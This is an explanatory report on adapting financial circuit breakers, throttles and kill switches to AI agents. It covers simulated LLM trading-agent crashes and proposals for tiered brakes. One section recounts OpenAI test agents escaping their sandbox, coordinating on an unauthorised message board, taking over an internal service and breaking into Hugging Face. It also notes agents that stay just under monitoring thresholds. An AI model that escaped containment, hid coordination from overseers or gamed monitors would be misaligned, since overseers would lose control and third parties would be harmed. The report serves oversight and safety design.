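When sterling fell, many firms' systems stopped quoting prices for between two and 30 minutes because the market had become disorderly. The pound was back above $1.20 within about 20 seconds of its low, so some of these firms stayed out long after this rebound, often because a manager had to approve the restart. BIS warns that if firms respond by making their systems even quicker to withdraw, each firm may be safer while the market as a whole becomes more fragile.

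A firm's risk limit helps other traders when it blocks unintended orders from a faulty program, but it can hurt them when it makes a healthy market maker stop buying just when buyers are most needed, as firms' private pauses did in May 2010. The limit works the same way in both cases because it is based only on how much the firm stands to lose.

### Why an order throttle resembles a cap on AI requests

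Suppose an exchange accepts at most 100 messages a second from each firm, and a faulty program tries to send 5,000 a second, each an order to buy 100 shares. The cap reduces the most the program can buy in a minute from 30 million shares to 600,000, so staff have 50 times as long to disconnect it before it does the same damage. The cap works even if the exchange does not know the program is faulty and prices have not moved. Other firms can trade as usual, and the firm with the faulty program can still trade, but more slowly.

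A cap on AI requests, the mildest measure in *Beyond Training*, has the same structure. The provider refuses or delays one customer's requests above a set rate, without affecting service for other customers.

The other market brakes are less similar to AI throttling. Halts and price bands depend on a price, and an AI service has no single number that shows within seconds whether something is going wrong. A speed bump does not limit volume, and a kill switch shuts the service off entirely.

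Throttles also have a weakness that a cap on AI requests would share. They have to be loose enough for a customer's busiest legitimate second. During the fault, Knight's program made about 1,500 trades a second across several venues, but it handled at least 1 percent of US share trading on ordinary days, so a throttle loose enough for its normal business might not have slowed the faulty orders much.

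The effect of a cap also depends on how the exchange handles the excess messages. If it queues them, they arrive late, and orders may trade at prices the sender no longer wants. If it rejects them, a badly written program may send them again. If cancellations count towards the cap, a market maker that has reached it cannot withdraw an outdated quote, and faster traders can exploit that quote. Exempting cancellations avoids this problem, but a faulty program can then still flood the exchange with them.

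A cap on the number of messages does not limit their size either. The mistaken sale at Citigroup began with a single entry, so no limit on how often the trader could submit orders would have caught it. Requests to an AI model vary in size at least as much as orders do. One may ask for a short answer, while another starts an AI agent that works for hours and takes thousands of actions. A limit of 60 requests a minute barely restricts a customer who runs such agents. The provider would also have to cap each request's computing time or number of actions, much as a broker has to check the value of each order as well as how often orders arrive.

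A trading firm capped at 100 messages a second on each of ten exchanges can still send 1,000 a second in total. The Market Access Rule addresses this by placing a limit at the broker, which can add up a customer's orders across exchanges. Similarly, a customer who spreads requests over several AI companies gets a separate allowance from each, and no company sees the total.

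## Do exchange-style brakes work on trading agents built on language models?

In a simulated market, a pause modelled on limit up-limit down did little to prevent crashes caused by trading agents built on language models. Freezing the agents' own orders worked much better, although that brake was set to trigger far more easily. Slowing the agents down made crashes shallower, but with enough agents the market still crashed. The results are from Wang and Saxena's *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026), a preprint from Texas A&M University.

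A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text, so an agent built on one can trade on news stories as well as prices. Such agents are slower than the programs that exchanges designed their brakes for. Wang and Saxena found that TradingAgents, a popular open-source design in which several AI roles discuss each trade, took more than four minutes to reach a decision in its fastest configuration. Hundreds of agents making the same decision within a few minutes are a greater danger than the speed of any one agent. The brokerage Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts with AI trading agents by September 2026.

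### How three models reacted to prices and news

Wang and Saxena first asked three models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, to buy, sell or hold in response to 108 market descriptions. The descriptions combined nine price changes over the previous five minutes, from a 6 percent fall to a 6 percent rise, with three companies and two versions of a 300-share holding, one just bought and one already down 3 percent. Half also included an unsourced headline reporting that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. Each model received every description three times because a model's answers to the same question can vary.

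DeepSeek and Gemini sold in every case that included the headline, and Luna sold in 77 percent of them. When the models sold, they nearly always sold the whole holding. Other bad news, such as a chief executive's resignation, had a similar effect on DeepSeek and Luna, the two models tested with it.

The models differed more when they saw only prices. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89 percent of cases when the price had dropped 6 percent and the holding was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall if the holding was new, but sometimes sold if the holding was losing money. A model like Luna can therefore start a crash by reacting to news but will not deepen one already under way, while a model like DeepSeek can do both.

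Luna was also less likely to sell on some false news. When the researchers replayed two real hoaxes, it held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions, usually replying that the report needed confirmation. But it sold everything on a third, a fake press release from 2000. A model's own caution is therefore useful but too unreliable to replace a brake.

### The simulated market

The simulated market has one asset, worth $100 throughout, and runs for an hour in one-second steps. At first, each share sold lowers the price by 0.04 cents. When prices swing sharply, that effect grows up to fivefold, to imitate the loss of liquidity in May 2010. Buyers who know the asset is worth $100 buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below that. If someone sells 800 shares a second, the price settles at about $90, where these buyers take all 800.

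Each agent manages 300 shares for one small investor and decides every 240 seconds, roughly the speed of TradingAgents. The decisions are staggered so that they don't all happen in the same second. For each decision, the simulation draws buy, sell or hold with the probabilities measured for the agent's model.

Three shocks start ten minutes into the hour:

- A false headline about an SEC investigation reaches 14 out of 15 agents on average. Without agents, it lowers the price by 0.1 percent.
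- A sell program with no link to the agents sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes, which lowers the price by 2.6 percent.
- A larger program sells 220,000 shares over five minutes. This "outside crash" takes the price down 9.2 percent and back within minutes, much like the Flash Crash.

Simple arithmetic nearly reproduces the figures for the two sell programs. Selling 120,000 shares in ten minutes means selling 200 a second, which the buyers absorb once the price is $2.50 below value. Selling 220,000 in five minutes means selling about 733 a second, which they absorb once the price is $9.17 below value.

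The same arithmetic shows why the agents are dangerous. Together, 400 agents hold 120,000 shares, as many as the smaller program sells, but after the headline they sell within one four-minute cycle. That is about 467 shares a second, which implies a discount of $5.80. The simulated price fell further, by 9.6 percent, probably because the orders come 300 shares at a time and sometimes bunch together.

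Wang and Saxena define a flash crash as any fall of at least 5 percent. With DeepSeek agents, the headline caused a flash crash in 2 percent of runs with 100 agents, 30 percent with 150 and 92 percent with 200. With 300 or more agents, every run crashed, whichever model the agents used.

### What each brake did

The simulation uses a simplified form of limit up-limit down's 5 percent band for large stocks, with the same 15-second wait and five-minute pause.

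The other brakes apply only to the agents, and none relies on the model to comply. The freeze blocks new orders from the agents for ten minutes when the price drops unusually fast. The loss limit stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3 percent of a full position, and a separate cap limits it to 300 shares. A source check lets an agent act on a headline only if a second source confirms it.

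The table shows the average deepest fall, in percent, with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| | False headline | Sell program | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| Agents without brakes | 9.6 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
| Limit up-limit down | 8.2 | 6.7 | 12.9 |
| Loss limit and position cap | 3.6 | 3.3 | 9.2 |
| Freeze on agents' orders | 1.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| Source check | 0.1 | 6.7 | 17.3 |

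The limit up-limit down pause never started after the false headline in any of the 300 runs, which covered all three models with 200 and 400 agents. The agents sold over four minutes, slowly enough for the price band to move down with the price, as real bands do in a slow fall. However, the real reference price moves only in steps, so the real rule might have paused trading in some runs where the simplified version did not.

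The pause did better in the outside crash, where it triggered about twice per run. The agents added 8.1 percentage points to that crash without the pause and 3.7 with it, a reduction of more than half. A reopening auction might have helped more by attracting buyers, but in the simulation the agents' orders wait in sequence until trading resumes.

The freeze removed the agents' whole contribution to both sell-program shocks and nearly all of the headline crash. The two brakes also had very different triggers, so this does not prove that a brake has to apply to the agents instead of the exchange. The freeze starts when the price falls by more than three times its normal one-minute variation, which in this market is about 20 cents on a $100 asset, while the limit up-limit down band is about $5 wide on each side. Pausing the whole exchange after every 20-cent drop might also have prevented these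 crashes, but it would have stopped everyone's trading, while the freeze lets other buyers and sellers continue.

The source check stopped only the headline crash, because it has no effect on agents that react to prices. It also has to work for nearly every agent. When it failed for a random half of 400 agents, the market still crashed in 88 percent of runs. A freeze installed by only half of the agents' owners would probably have a similar problem after a headline, because about 200 agents could still sell.

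### Why a limit that sells made things worse

Wang and Saxena also tested a loss limit that works as many investors would expect, selling the holding like a stop-loss order. With the same 3 percent threshold, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs.

Each round of sales pushed more agents to their limit, as in any cascade of forced selling. If all 400 agents sold in the same second, their 120,000 shares would lower the price by $48 even before liquidity thinned. The freeze could not stop this in the outside crash because the stop-loss orders bypassed it, and the price collapsed in all 150 runs.

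An agent that stops trading adds nothing to the fall, and its owner still has the shares when the price recovers. But the owner also keeps the shares if the bad news is true. In a test of that case, the asset's real value dropped by 8 percent. Without brakes, 400 agents drove the price another 9.6 to 11.1 percent below the new value, and their investors ended up 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points worse off than if they had kept their shares. With the freeze and the loss limit, the price ended within 0.1 percent of the new value.

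That result answers the worry about trapping investors, but only for a single drop in a company's value that the market recognises quickly. If the value kept falling for days, an agent that had stopped trading would need a person to decide whether to sell, and an hour-long simulation can't show what that delay would cost.

### Would slower agents be safer?

A provider could slow the agents by making them wait longer between decisions. The table shows how this affected 400 DeepSeek agents without brakes.

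| Time between decisions | Headline runs that crashed | Deepest fall, sell program | Deepest fall, outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 100 percent | 24.2 percent | 35.9 percent |
| 120 seconds | 100 percent | 13.6 percent | 24.6 percent |
| 240 seconds | 100 percent | 6.6 percent | 17.3 percent |
| 60 to 600 seconds, different for each agent | 13 percent | 5.4 percent | 13.3 percent |

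Each doubling of the interval between decisions cut the amount the agents added to the outside crash by a little under half, from 26.7 percentage points to 15.4 and then 8.1. An agent that decides every minute has about five chances to sell during the five-minute crash, while one that decides every four minutes has one or two. Slower agents delay more of their sales until the worst is over, or never make them because the price has recovered.

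This is the experiment's clearest evidence for throttling. It also means faster models would make the problem worse unless someone added a delay. AI companies compete to make their models respond quickly, so the four-minute cycle that limits the damage here may not last.

Slowing the agents did not prevent the headline crash when they all had the same interval. Any agent that saw the headline was likely to sell at its next decision, and even a four-minute interval was too short for the buyers to absorb all the shares. Giving each agent its own interval, between one and ten minutes, spread out the sales and cut crashes from 100 to 13 percent of runs. But when the number of these agents rose by 50 percent, to 600, the market crashed in 97 percent of runs.

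Splitting each sale into smaller orders had the same limitation. When each agent split its sale into four orders over one cycle, the headline never caused a crash with 200 agents but always did with 400. Delays and smaller orders raise the number of agents a market can absorb, so a regulator who chose a safe delay would have to lengthen it as more people used agents.

An order throttle like those at exchanges would not help, because an agent here sends at most one order every four minutes. A cap would have to apply to the agents' combined sales of a stock, and the agents may belong to hundreds of customers at several brokers.

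### Would it help if the agents were different?

Mixing the three models reduced the deepest fall in the outside crash from 17.3 to 12.8 percent, mainly because the agents using Luna, a third of the total, did not sell in response to prices alone. Mixing did not help with the headline, because all three models usually sold in response to it.

Giving the agents different instructions had less predictable results. Wang and Saxena told them to act as five kinds of investor, including a cautious retiree and a momentum trader, who buys when prices rise and sells when they fall. With DeepSeek, the headline then crashed the market in only 4 percent of runs with 200 agents, but in every run with 400. With Luna, the momentum traders sold into the outside crash and deepened it from 9.2 to 12.7 percent. Variety among agents helps only if some hold or buy when the others are selling.

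### The cost in false halts

The freeze also triggered when nothing was wrong, because the agents' ordinary trades sometimes moved the price far enough. In a calm hour, 400 DeepSeek agents triggered it an average of 0.6 times and 400 Gemini agents triggered it 2.4 times. Each freeze lasts ten minutes, so the Gemini agents would have been unable to trade for about 24 minutes of an average calm hour. Luna agents did not trade in calm hours.

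Raising the trigger from three to five times the normal variation reduced false halts to 0.2 an hour for DeepSeek and 1.5 for Gemini. With the loss limit also in place, the deepest fall after each shock was still within 1.5 percentage points of its level without agents. The higher trigger looks worthwhile for DeepSeek, since it removes two thirds of the false halts and weakens protection only slightly. Gemini agents would still have been frozen for a quarter of the time.

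False halts would probably be more frequent in a real market. The simulation draws its random price changes from a bell curve, which makes sudden large moves much rarer than they are in real stocks. But a false halt does less harm to a small investor than to a market maker, because an agent that manages someone's savings rarely needs to trade in the next ten minutes.

### How far the results can be trusted

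Wang and Saxena tested the brakes in the simulation by varying 15 settings, including the number of buyers, the effect of each sale on the price and the size of the holdings. With the freeze and the loss limit, the deepest fall was always within 1.1 percentage points of the fall without agents. They also replaced the recorded probabilities with live decisions by Luna, using about 10,000 calls to the model. With 200 agents, the headline crashed the market in nine runs out of ten, the same as with the recorded probabilities.

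Some of the other results are less stable because each probability rests on only nine answers from the model. When the researchers redrew those answers at random, the share of runs in which the sell program became a crash ranged from 40 to 100 percent with 300 DeepSeek agents, and from 0 to 100 percent with 800 Gemini agents. The main results are more stable because DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time.

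The market is also thin. Selling $12 million of shares over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6 percent, which would be a lot for a large company's stock. When the market was made two, five and ten times as deep, the number of agents needed for a headline crash rose roughly in proportion. At five times the depth, a crash took 1,500 agents, about 1 percent of the accounts Robinhood reported. But those 1,500 would all have to hold the same stock and follow the same model's decisions, and real customers spread their money over many stocks.

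A more serious weakness of the simulation is that its buyers never leave. They always know what the asset is worth, and they buy more as the price drops. In May 2010 and in the sterling crash of 2016, much of the harm came from market makers who withdrew when their own safeguards were triggered. If language-model agents became market makers, the same freeze would remove buyers during a fall. The simulation therefore tests the brake on agents that mostly sell, where it is least likely to do harm.

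The researchers also designed both the brakes and the shocks. The ten-minute freeze is twice as long as the outside crash and the same length as the smaller sell program, so the agents are out of the market for most of the danger. In a fall that lasted an hour, they would start trading again while prices were still dropping. Another sharp drop could trigger a new freeze, and the brake would then act as a throttle, letting a few sales through every ten minutes. An independent team would need to test the brakes on shocks whose length the designers did not know in advance.

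The evidence makes it plausible that a simple rule outside the model can stop agents from making a crash worse. The exact percentages are much less informative because they depend on the depth of an imaginary market.

### Other simulations

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues found a more reassuring result for language models in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*. In their simulation, AI investors had to decide whether to withdraw money from a shared fund, where withdrawals by some can make others want to leave too. Investors that used Q-learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error, all withdrew even when the fund was healthy. Language-model investors never did so, but their decisions became unpredictable when the fund's condition was middling.

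These results probably differ from Wang and Saxena's because the models had different information. A language model that can see a fund is healthy has a reason to stay invested, whereas the false headline gave the trading agents a reason to sell and they had no way to check it. Both results are consistent with models mostly responding sensibly to what they are told, which would make bad information the main danger. That is a reason to check the sources of news, but it does not explain why DeepSeek sold in response to falling prices alone.

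Wang and Saxena also cite an experiment by Ross and colleagues, in which language-model traders that read the same misleading commentary mispriced an asset together. More capable models behaved more alike. If that holds generally, agents may become less varied as models improve, and brakes that work on identical agents will matter more.

In *Project Logos* (2026), BIS, the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank will put language-model agents in charge of simulated investment portfolios and compare them with managers that follow fixed rules. BIS listed the project as ongoing on June 4, 2026, and had given no results. According to the project's poster, the researchers plan to look for the causes of similar behaviour among agents, study how it grows under stress, and test interventions. The project concerns how managers divide their money among investments, so its results may be more relevant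 to herding than to brakes that have to act within seconds.

### What regulators have said

The Bank of England has raised the idea of brakes on AI trading but has not proposed any. In her June 2026 speech, Breeden said that trading firms seemed to use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. If agents responded to the same trigger in similar ways, they could worsen market volatility. She listed several questions that simulations could explore, including one about circuit breakers and kill switches and another about whether regulators could build public goals into the agents' own goals.

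Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* gave the idea more prominence than the speech did. According to the article, a committee of British MPs criticised the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority in January for a "wait-and-see approach" to AI. Doing research before regulating is easier to defend for brakes than for most AI rules, because a badly chosen threshold can worsen a crash, as happened in China in 2016, but the case for waiting would be stronger if the simulations were further along.

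The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, has concentrated on what individual firms should do. Its draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), published in June, offers banks, insurers and other financial firms 12 non-binding practices to choose from, covering matters such as the role of a firm's board, data quality and human oversight.

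The final version, published on October 15, is stricter about AI agents. In it, the FSB says firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. The FSB also dropped its earlier advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees" and now warns that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a further warning that highly autonomous agents may act "outside intended boundaries".

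Breeden had said it would probably be unrealistic to keep a person involved in everything an agent does. The two positions are compatible if only unusual actions need approval, such as selling a whole holding because of one news report. In Wang and Saxena's market, such a rule would act as a long and uneven delay. If 400 investors approved their sales at an even pace over an hour, the agents would sell about 33 shares a second, and the price would stay only about 40 cents below value. But investors frightened by the same headline might all approve within minutes.

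American officials have similar concerns. *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in November, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr discussed how traders might respond to new information if they relied on a few AI models trained on overlapping data. He also warned that agents could speed up withdrawals from banks.

Existing designs mostly leave the brakes to whoever deploys the agents. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 published trading agents and found none that described a way to halt trading without waiting for the model. Seven had public code, and none of it contained a loss or position limit outside the model. These are research prototypes with no connection to a broker, so the missing brakes have not yet done any harm. Once someone connects such an agent to a brokerage account, the broker's checks under the Market Access Rule apply, but an ordinary sale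 of 300 shares worth $30,000 would pass them. A broker could detect the danger only by noticing that hundreds of its customers' agents were selling the same stock at once, and it could not see agents at other brokers.

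## What would a brake of this kind need in order to work on AI systems in general?

A general brake on AI systems would need a measurable trigger, coverage of every place where the work could continue, a body with the authority to use it, a plan for the tasks it interrupts, and a rule for restarting. Stock exchanges have most of these because they run the markets they slow down. An AI company can arrange them for its own systems, but nobody can yet do so across companies or countries. The bills and guidance that appeared in 2026 deal mainly with stopping AI systems and much less with slowing them.

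### The DeepMind proposal

*Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes the fullest design, a system of tiered circuit breakers for markets where AI agents hire one another. To produce a financial report, for example, one agent might pay a second to find a company's filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse them. A large group of agents could do things that no single agent could, so testing each one separately might miss a danger.

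In this design, software continuously monitors the market for signs of trouble, such as a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group of agents using an unusual share of the computing power, or a jump in the rate at which agents create new tools. When a measure passes its threshold, the response comes in steps. The mildest step either raises the cost of each transaction or limits how many requests agents can send, and it applies only to certain agents or one part of the market. The most severe step pauses all non-essential agent activity. A halt automatically triggers an analysis of the problem, and full operation resumes only once the analysts have identified what happened and, if necessary, contained it.

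Raising the cost of each transaction, unlike capping requests, stops the least valuable activity first. Suppose one agent earns a tenth of a cent from each of 50,000 transactions an hour, and another earns a dollar from each of 50. A charge of a fifth of a cent per transaction makes the first agent's business unprofitable and barely affects the second. But a charge restrains only agents that take cost into account, and an agent instructed to finish a task at any price would keep going.

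Tomašev and colleagues give no numerical thresholds and do not define which activity is essential. Their design also assumes a purpose-built market in which agents reach the outside world only through monitored gateways and each has a registered identity linked to a legal owner. Agents on the open internet have neither the gateways nor the registered identities. The proposal is best read as a list of what a brake would need, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of the measures do not yet exist in practice.

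### A trigger without a price

An AI service has no equivalent of a stock price to trigger a brake. In *Useful Is Not Governable*, the essayist meelod considers this the strongest objection to borrowing from finance, because the harm from a biased hiring tool or a misleading medical summary can be slow and hard to measure.

Throttling is meant for harm that grows with speed and volume. In those cases an operator can count payments, outgoing messages, money spent or requests to a model, depending on what the system does. A circuit breaker would not help with a biased hiring tool, because each decision looks ordinary and the pattern takes months to appear.

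Even a quantity easy to count needs a sensible reference level. Suppose an AI provider normally handles 10,000 requests a minute, and an alarm sounds when the current rate is 20 percent above the average of the last five minutes. A fault then makes agents start more agents, and request volume grows by 4 percent a minute.

| Minutes since the growth began | Requests per minute | Above the five-minute average | Above the normal 10,000 |
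|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12,200 | 10 percent | 22 percent |
| 10 | 14,800 | 10 percent | 48 percent |
| 30 | 32,400 | 10 percent | 224 percent |
| 60 | 105,200 | 10 percent | 952 percent |

After an hour, the volume has grown more than tenfold without setting off the alarm, because the average rises with the volume. A stock that falls slowly can avoid triggering its price band in the same way. Steady growth sets off this alarm only above about 7.8 percent a minute, and growth just below that rate would multiply the volume about ninetyfold in an hour.

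The same 20 percent alarm would sound before the end of the fifth minute if it used a fixed baseline of 10,000. But a fixed baseline can also cause false halts, because demand also rises for harmless reasons. The next table assumes the provider adjusts the baseline for time of day and day of the week, and checks demand against it once an hour. It also assumes that normal demand varies around the baseline in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percent, independently from one hour to the next.

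| Alarm level above the baseline | Time until it sounds at 4 percent growth a minute | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 4.6 minutes | 2 days |
| 30 percent | 6.7 minutes | 1 month |
| 50 percent | 10.3 minutes | 400 years |

Raising the alarm level from 20 to 30 percent delays the alarm by about two minutes and removes nearly all the false alarms. The 400-year figure is unrealistic, however, because real demand does not follow a bell curve. A product launch or a breakdown at a rival provider could raise volume by half within minutes, and customers might badly need the service then. The baseline also goes out of date. If the business grows by 10 percent a month, ordinary demand passes the 20 percent level after two months, so the provider has to keep resetting the baseline. Each reset can make a harmful increase look normal.

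The harm from a false alarm depends on the response it triggers. If demand is 13,500 requests a minute and the alarm caps volume at 13,000, fewer than 4 percent of requests have to wait, whereas a halt would block them all. A provider can therefore use a sensitive trigger for a cap but needs a much less sensitive one for a halt. It could also keep the moving average as a second alarm for sudden jumps, as many European exchanges do with their price limits.

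Agents might learn where the threshold is. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to stay just below a fixed threshold, for example by spacing out their transactions, and recommend hidden triggers that change over time. Secrecy would also weaken any magnet effect among customers, who might otherwise rush to submit work before a cap takes effect. But businesses that depend on an AI service need to know when it might slow down. A provider could publish what it will do and keep the exact threshold secret. Secrecy matters less for a simple cap, since an agent that stays just below the cap is still complying with it.

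An AI system that monitors other AI systems could trigger the brake where counting cannot, but such monitors miss a lot. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that the AI company Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. Counting is cruder, but it does not depend on a model recognising bad intentions.

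### The Hugging Face incident as a test case

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents. While trying to solve the test problems, the agents got out of their closed test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, is the main account and lists several earlier warnings.

| Date | What someone noticed | What OpenAI did |
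|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders of incident response still did not know about the message board in early July |
| June 27 | A security alert showed agents probing the internal research network | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| July 4 and 5 | Heavy agent activity made an internal software service unavailable | OpenAI took the service offline and rebuilt it, and the tests resumed on July 7 |
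| July 19 | An alert showed unusual account activity | Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

The break-in took place between July 11 and 13, and the alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests came six days after it ended. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, but OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until July 20. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

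The number of messages between agents is the best candidate for an automatic trigger. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unauthorised message board between July 7 and 13. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

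These agents were supposed to work separately, so the correct number of messages was zero. This avoids the baseline problem, because zero does not change with the time of day or as the business grows. The agents averaged about 10,000 messages and files a day. At that rate, a limit of 100 a day would have triggered a pause in about 15 minutes, although traffic was probably much lighter at first.

Counting the messages would have been harder at the time than it looks now. The agents left them through a service meant to supply software, and after OpenAI rebuilt that service, they found a different way to leave messages. A counter built for the old method would have missed the new one. A broader count, such as every change an agent made to the shared service, would have been more reliable but might have included some legitimate work.

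A cap on requests to that service might have prevented the July 4 outage, but the outage also led staff to discover that agents had taken control of the service. A throttle can hide the symptom that would have alerted people, so reaching the cap should raise an alarm as well as slow the agents down.

OpenAI's main failure was not acting on its warnings. On June 27, the alert reached people who had the power to stop the test, and they decided to let it continue. Knight Capital's staff also received warnings before their software failed, but hardly anyone read the emails. An automatic pause would have stopped OpenAI's test without anyone having to decide. No customer was waiting for the results, so a false halt would only have delayed some research. The same trigger would need much stronger evidence in a service that hospitals or banks use.

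Throttling gains time only for work that does not depend on the agents' speed, such as the staff's investigations after June 27 and July 4. The agents reached the internet early on July 8 and first ran commands on Hugging Face's systems less than four days later. At a tenth of the speed, the same progress would have taken more than five weeks. But the agents' own activity set off the alert of July 19, so slowing them would probably have delayed the alert too.

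### Reaching every place where the work can continue

When CME paused sterling futures in October 2016, the pound kept falling on other platforms. Requests to AI models can also move to other providers when one restricts them. Suppose a company's agents send 900 requests a minute, divided equally among three providers, and one cuts its share from 300 to 100. If the company's software sends the refused 200 to the other two, the total is still 900.

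A single identity for each agent, shared across providers, would help. In the design by Tomašev and colleagues, the registered identity also covers any agents that an agent creates, so providers could add up the activity of all of one owner's agents. A broker's limit similarly covers orders sent to several exchanges. Competing companies would have to share customer data, and an owner could still use a provider that had not joined the scheme.

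Privately run models are harder to control. Anyone with a copy of a model can run it on their own machines, and Gulf News points out that a provider's control over its own service does not extend to those copies. One remedy, proposed in 2024 by the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, is a chip that runs only with a valid authorisation. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist but would need protection against sophisticated tampering, and that countries would have to coordinate to get it into all advanced AI chips. Rebholz, who runs a company that monitors agents, said in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* that a universal switch would be like shutting down the internet worldwide.

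It is more practical to put the brake where the agents' actions arrive. A stock exchange halts orders regardless of which program sent them or where it runs. Banks, cloud companies and websites that host software could limit how fast any automated customer can act, whether its model belongs to a large provider or runs on a private computer. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, the successful freeze blocked the agents' orders without relying on the models to cooperate. However, each service would have a record of only its own share of an agent's activity, and some harmful uses, such as getting help with designing a weapon, would not pass through any of these services.

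A brake can miss some systems even inside one company. By July 23, OpenAI's staff believed they had shut down all work with the model family behind the Hugging Face break-in, but on July 29 they found another version still running. Legal rules can have gaps too. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* warns that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the internal model that did most of the work in the break-in.

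### Who may call a halt?

A US stock exchange does not have to persuade anyone during a crash, because its halt binds every trader. With AI, the software company and its customer may both have a claim to decide whether to slow or stop the system. If a hospital uses AI to schedule operations, the software company may see a fault that the hospital cannot, while the hospital knows which patients would suffer if the system stopped. They can agree in advance which measures the company may take alone and which need the hospital's consent.

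Tomašev and colleagues want several independent bodies to have the power to investigate agent markets and intervene in them. They also warn that bad actors, including a powerful group of agents, could seize any central enforcement system and use it against others. For example, a company that controlled the brake could slow its competitors' agents. One safeguard would be to let the brake's operator impose short slowdowns alone but require a second body to approve longer ones.

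The military analyst Paul Scharre argues that rival militaries have no equivalent of the stock market referee who can call a halt. If two countries' autonomous weapons began reacting to each other at machine speed, as trading programs did in May 2010, nobody would have the authority to pause both sides. If one country paused alone, its rival could continue, much as sellers could keep selling in 2010 after some market makers withdrew.

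This is a strong objection to relying on circuit breakers between states. Two kinds of limit could still work. A military can adopt rules that benefit it whatever its rival does, such as requiring a person's approval before its weapons fire first, because an accidental war would harm it too. Rivals can also agree before a crisis on how to signal and verify a pause, although each would have to trust that the other's weapons had stopped. Competing AI companies in one country face an easier problem because their government can act as referee. Companies in different countries are closer to Scharre's case, and Tomašev and colleagues call for international agreements so that dangerous agents have no safe haven.

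### Work that is half finished

A trading halt leaves little work unfinished, because each order has either traded or not, but an AI agent may be halted in the middle of a long task. Suppose an agent is moving 1,000 customer records from an old database to a new one and deletes each original after copying it. If it is halted after 400, neither database will have all the customers.

Stopping an agent may also fail to stop actions it has already started. Gulf News gives the example of an agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system. The payment may still go through after the agent is stopped, so the business has to find out whether it is pending or complete. The agent may also have passed part of its task to other agents, which keep working after it stops. Tomašev and colleagues therefore argue that anyone who can interrupt an agent also needs a reliable record of everything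 it has delegated.

Slowing the agent has an advantage over stopping it, because at a tenth of its normal speed it still moves all 1,000 records, and staff have ten times as long to notice a mistake. If the brake has to stop the agent completely, the designers can mark safe stopping points in advance, such as the end of each batch of 50 records. But these points are of little use if the agent is stealing the records, so the operator also needs a way to stop it at once.

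An agent that ignores an order to stop can do little if its passwords and access keys no longer work. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells Agent Kill Switch, which blocks these credentials, according to Axios. It can halt a single request, one agent or a whole company's account. Sherlock of the security firm ProCircular told IT Brew that an agent's access should expire after a set time. An agent given one hour's access loses it after an hour unless someone renews it, even if the owner has lost track of the agent.

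Operators can also practise stopping their agents. Homeland Security Newswire describes a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells its agents to stop, then checks that they have stopped acting and can no longer reach any systems. It recommends running the drill with agents working as a team, because testing one agent at a time can miss what they do together.

### When to start again

Most trading halts end after a fixed number of minutes, which suits a market that is short of buyers, but waiting does not repair a faulty AI model. The Hugging Face incident shows the danger of restarting too early. OpenAI rebuilt the compromised service on July 6 and resumed the tests on July 7, before the leaders of its incident response understood what the agents had been using the service for. By July 8, the agents were leaving messages for one another again.

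Tomašev and colleagues avoid this by making the restart depend on a diagnosis. But a false halt could then last for days, because proving that nothing is wrong can take longer than finding a fault. This makes a sensitive trigger harder to justify than if false halts lasted only minutes. A compromise would be to let slowdowns expire automatically unless someone renews them, but keep full halts in place until someone lifts them.

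The reopening also needs a plan for the backlog. Suppose a service that normally handles 10,000 requests a minute stops for 15 minutes and queues new requests. It reopens with 150,000 waiting. If its alarm sounds at 12,000 requests a minute, the service can process at most 2,000 queued requests a minute on top of its normal load, so clearing the queue takes at least 75 minutes. Releasing everything at once would set off the alarm again, as backlogs of sell orders may have done in China. The provider could instead discard old requests and ask customers to resend only those they still need.

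An AI provider could test the repair by restarting a tenth of the agents at low speed and watching the measure that triggered the halt, just as an exchange tests demand in a reopening auction. This would not reveal faults that appear only when many agents interact, so the provider would have to increase the number of agents in steps.

### Slowing or stopping in current policy

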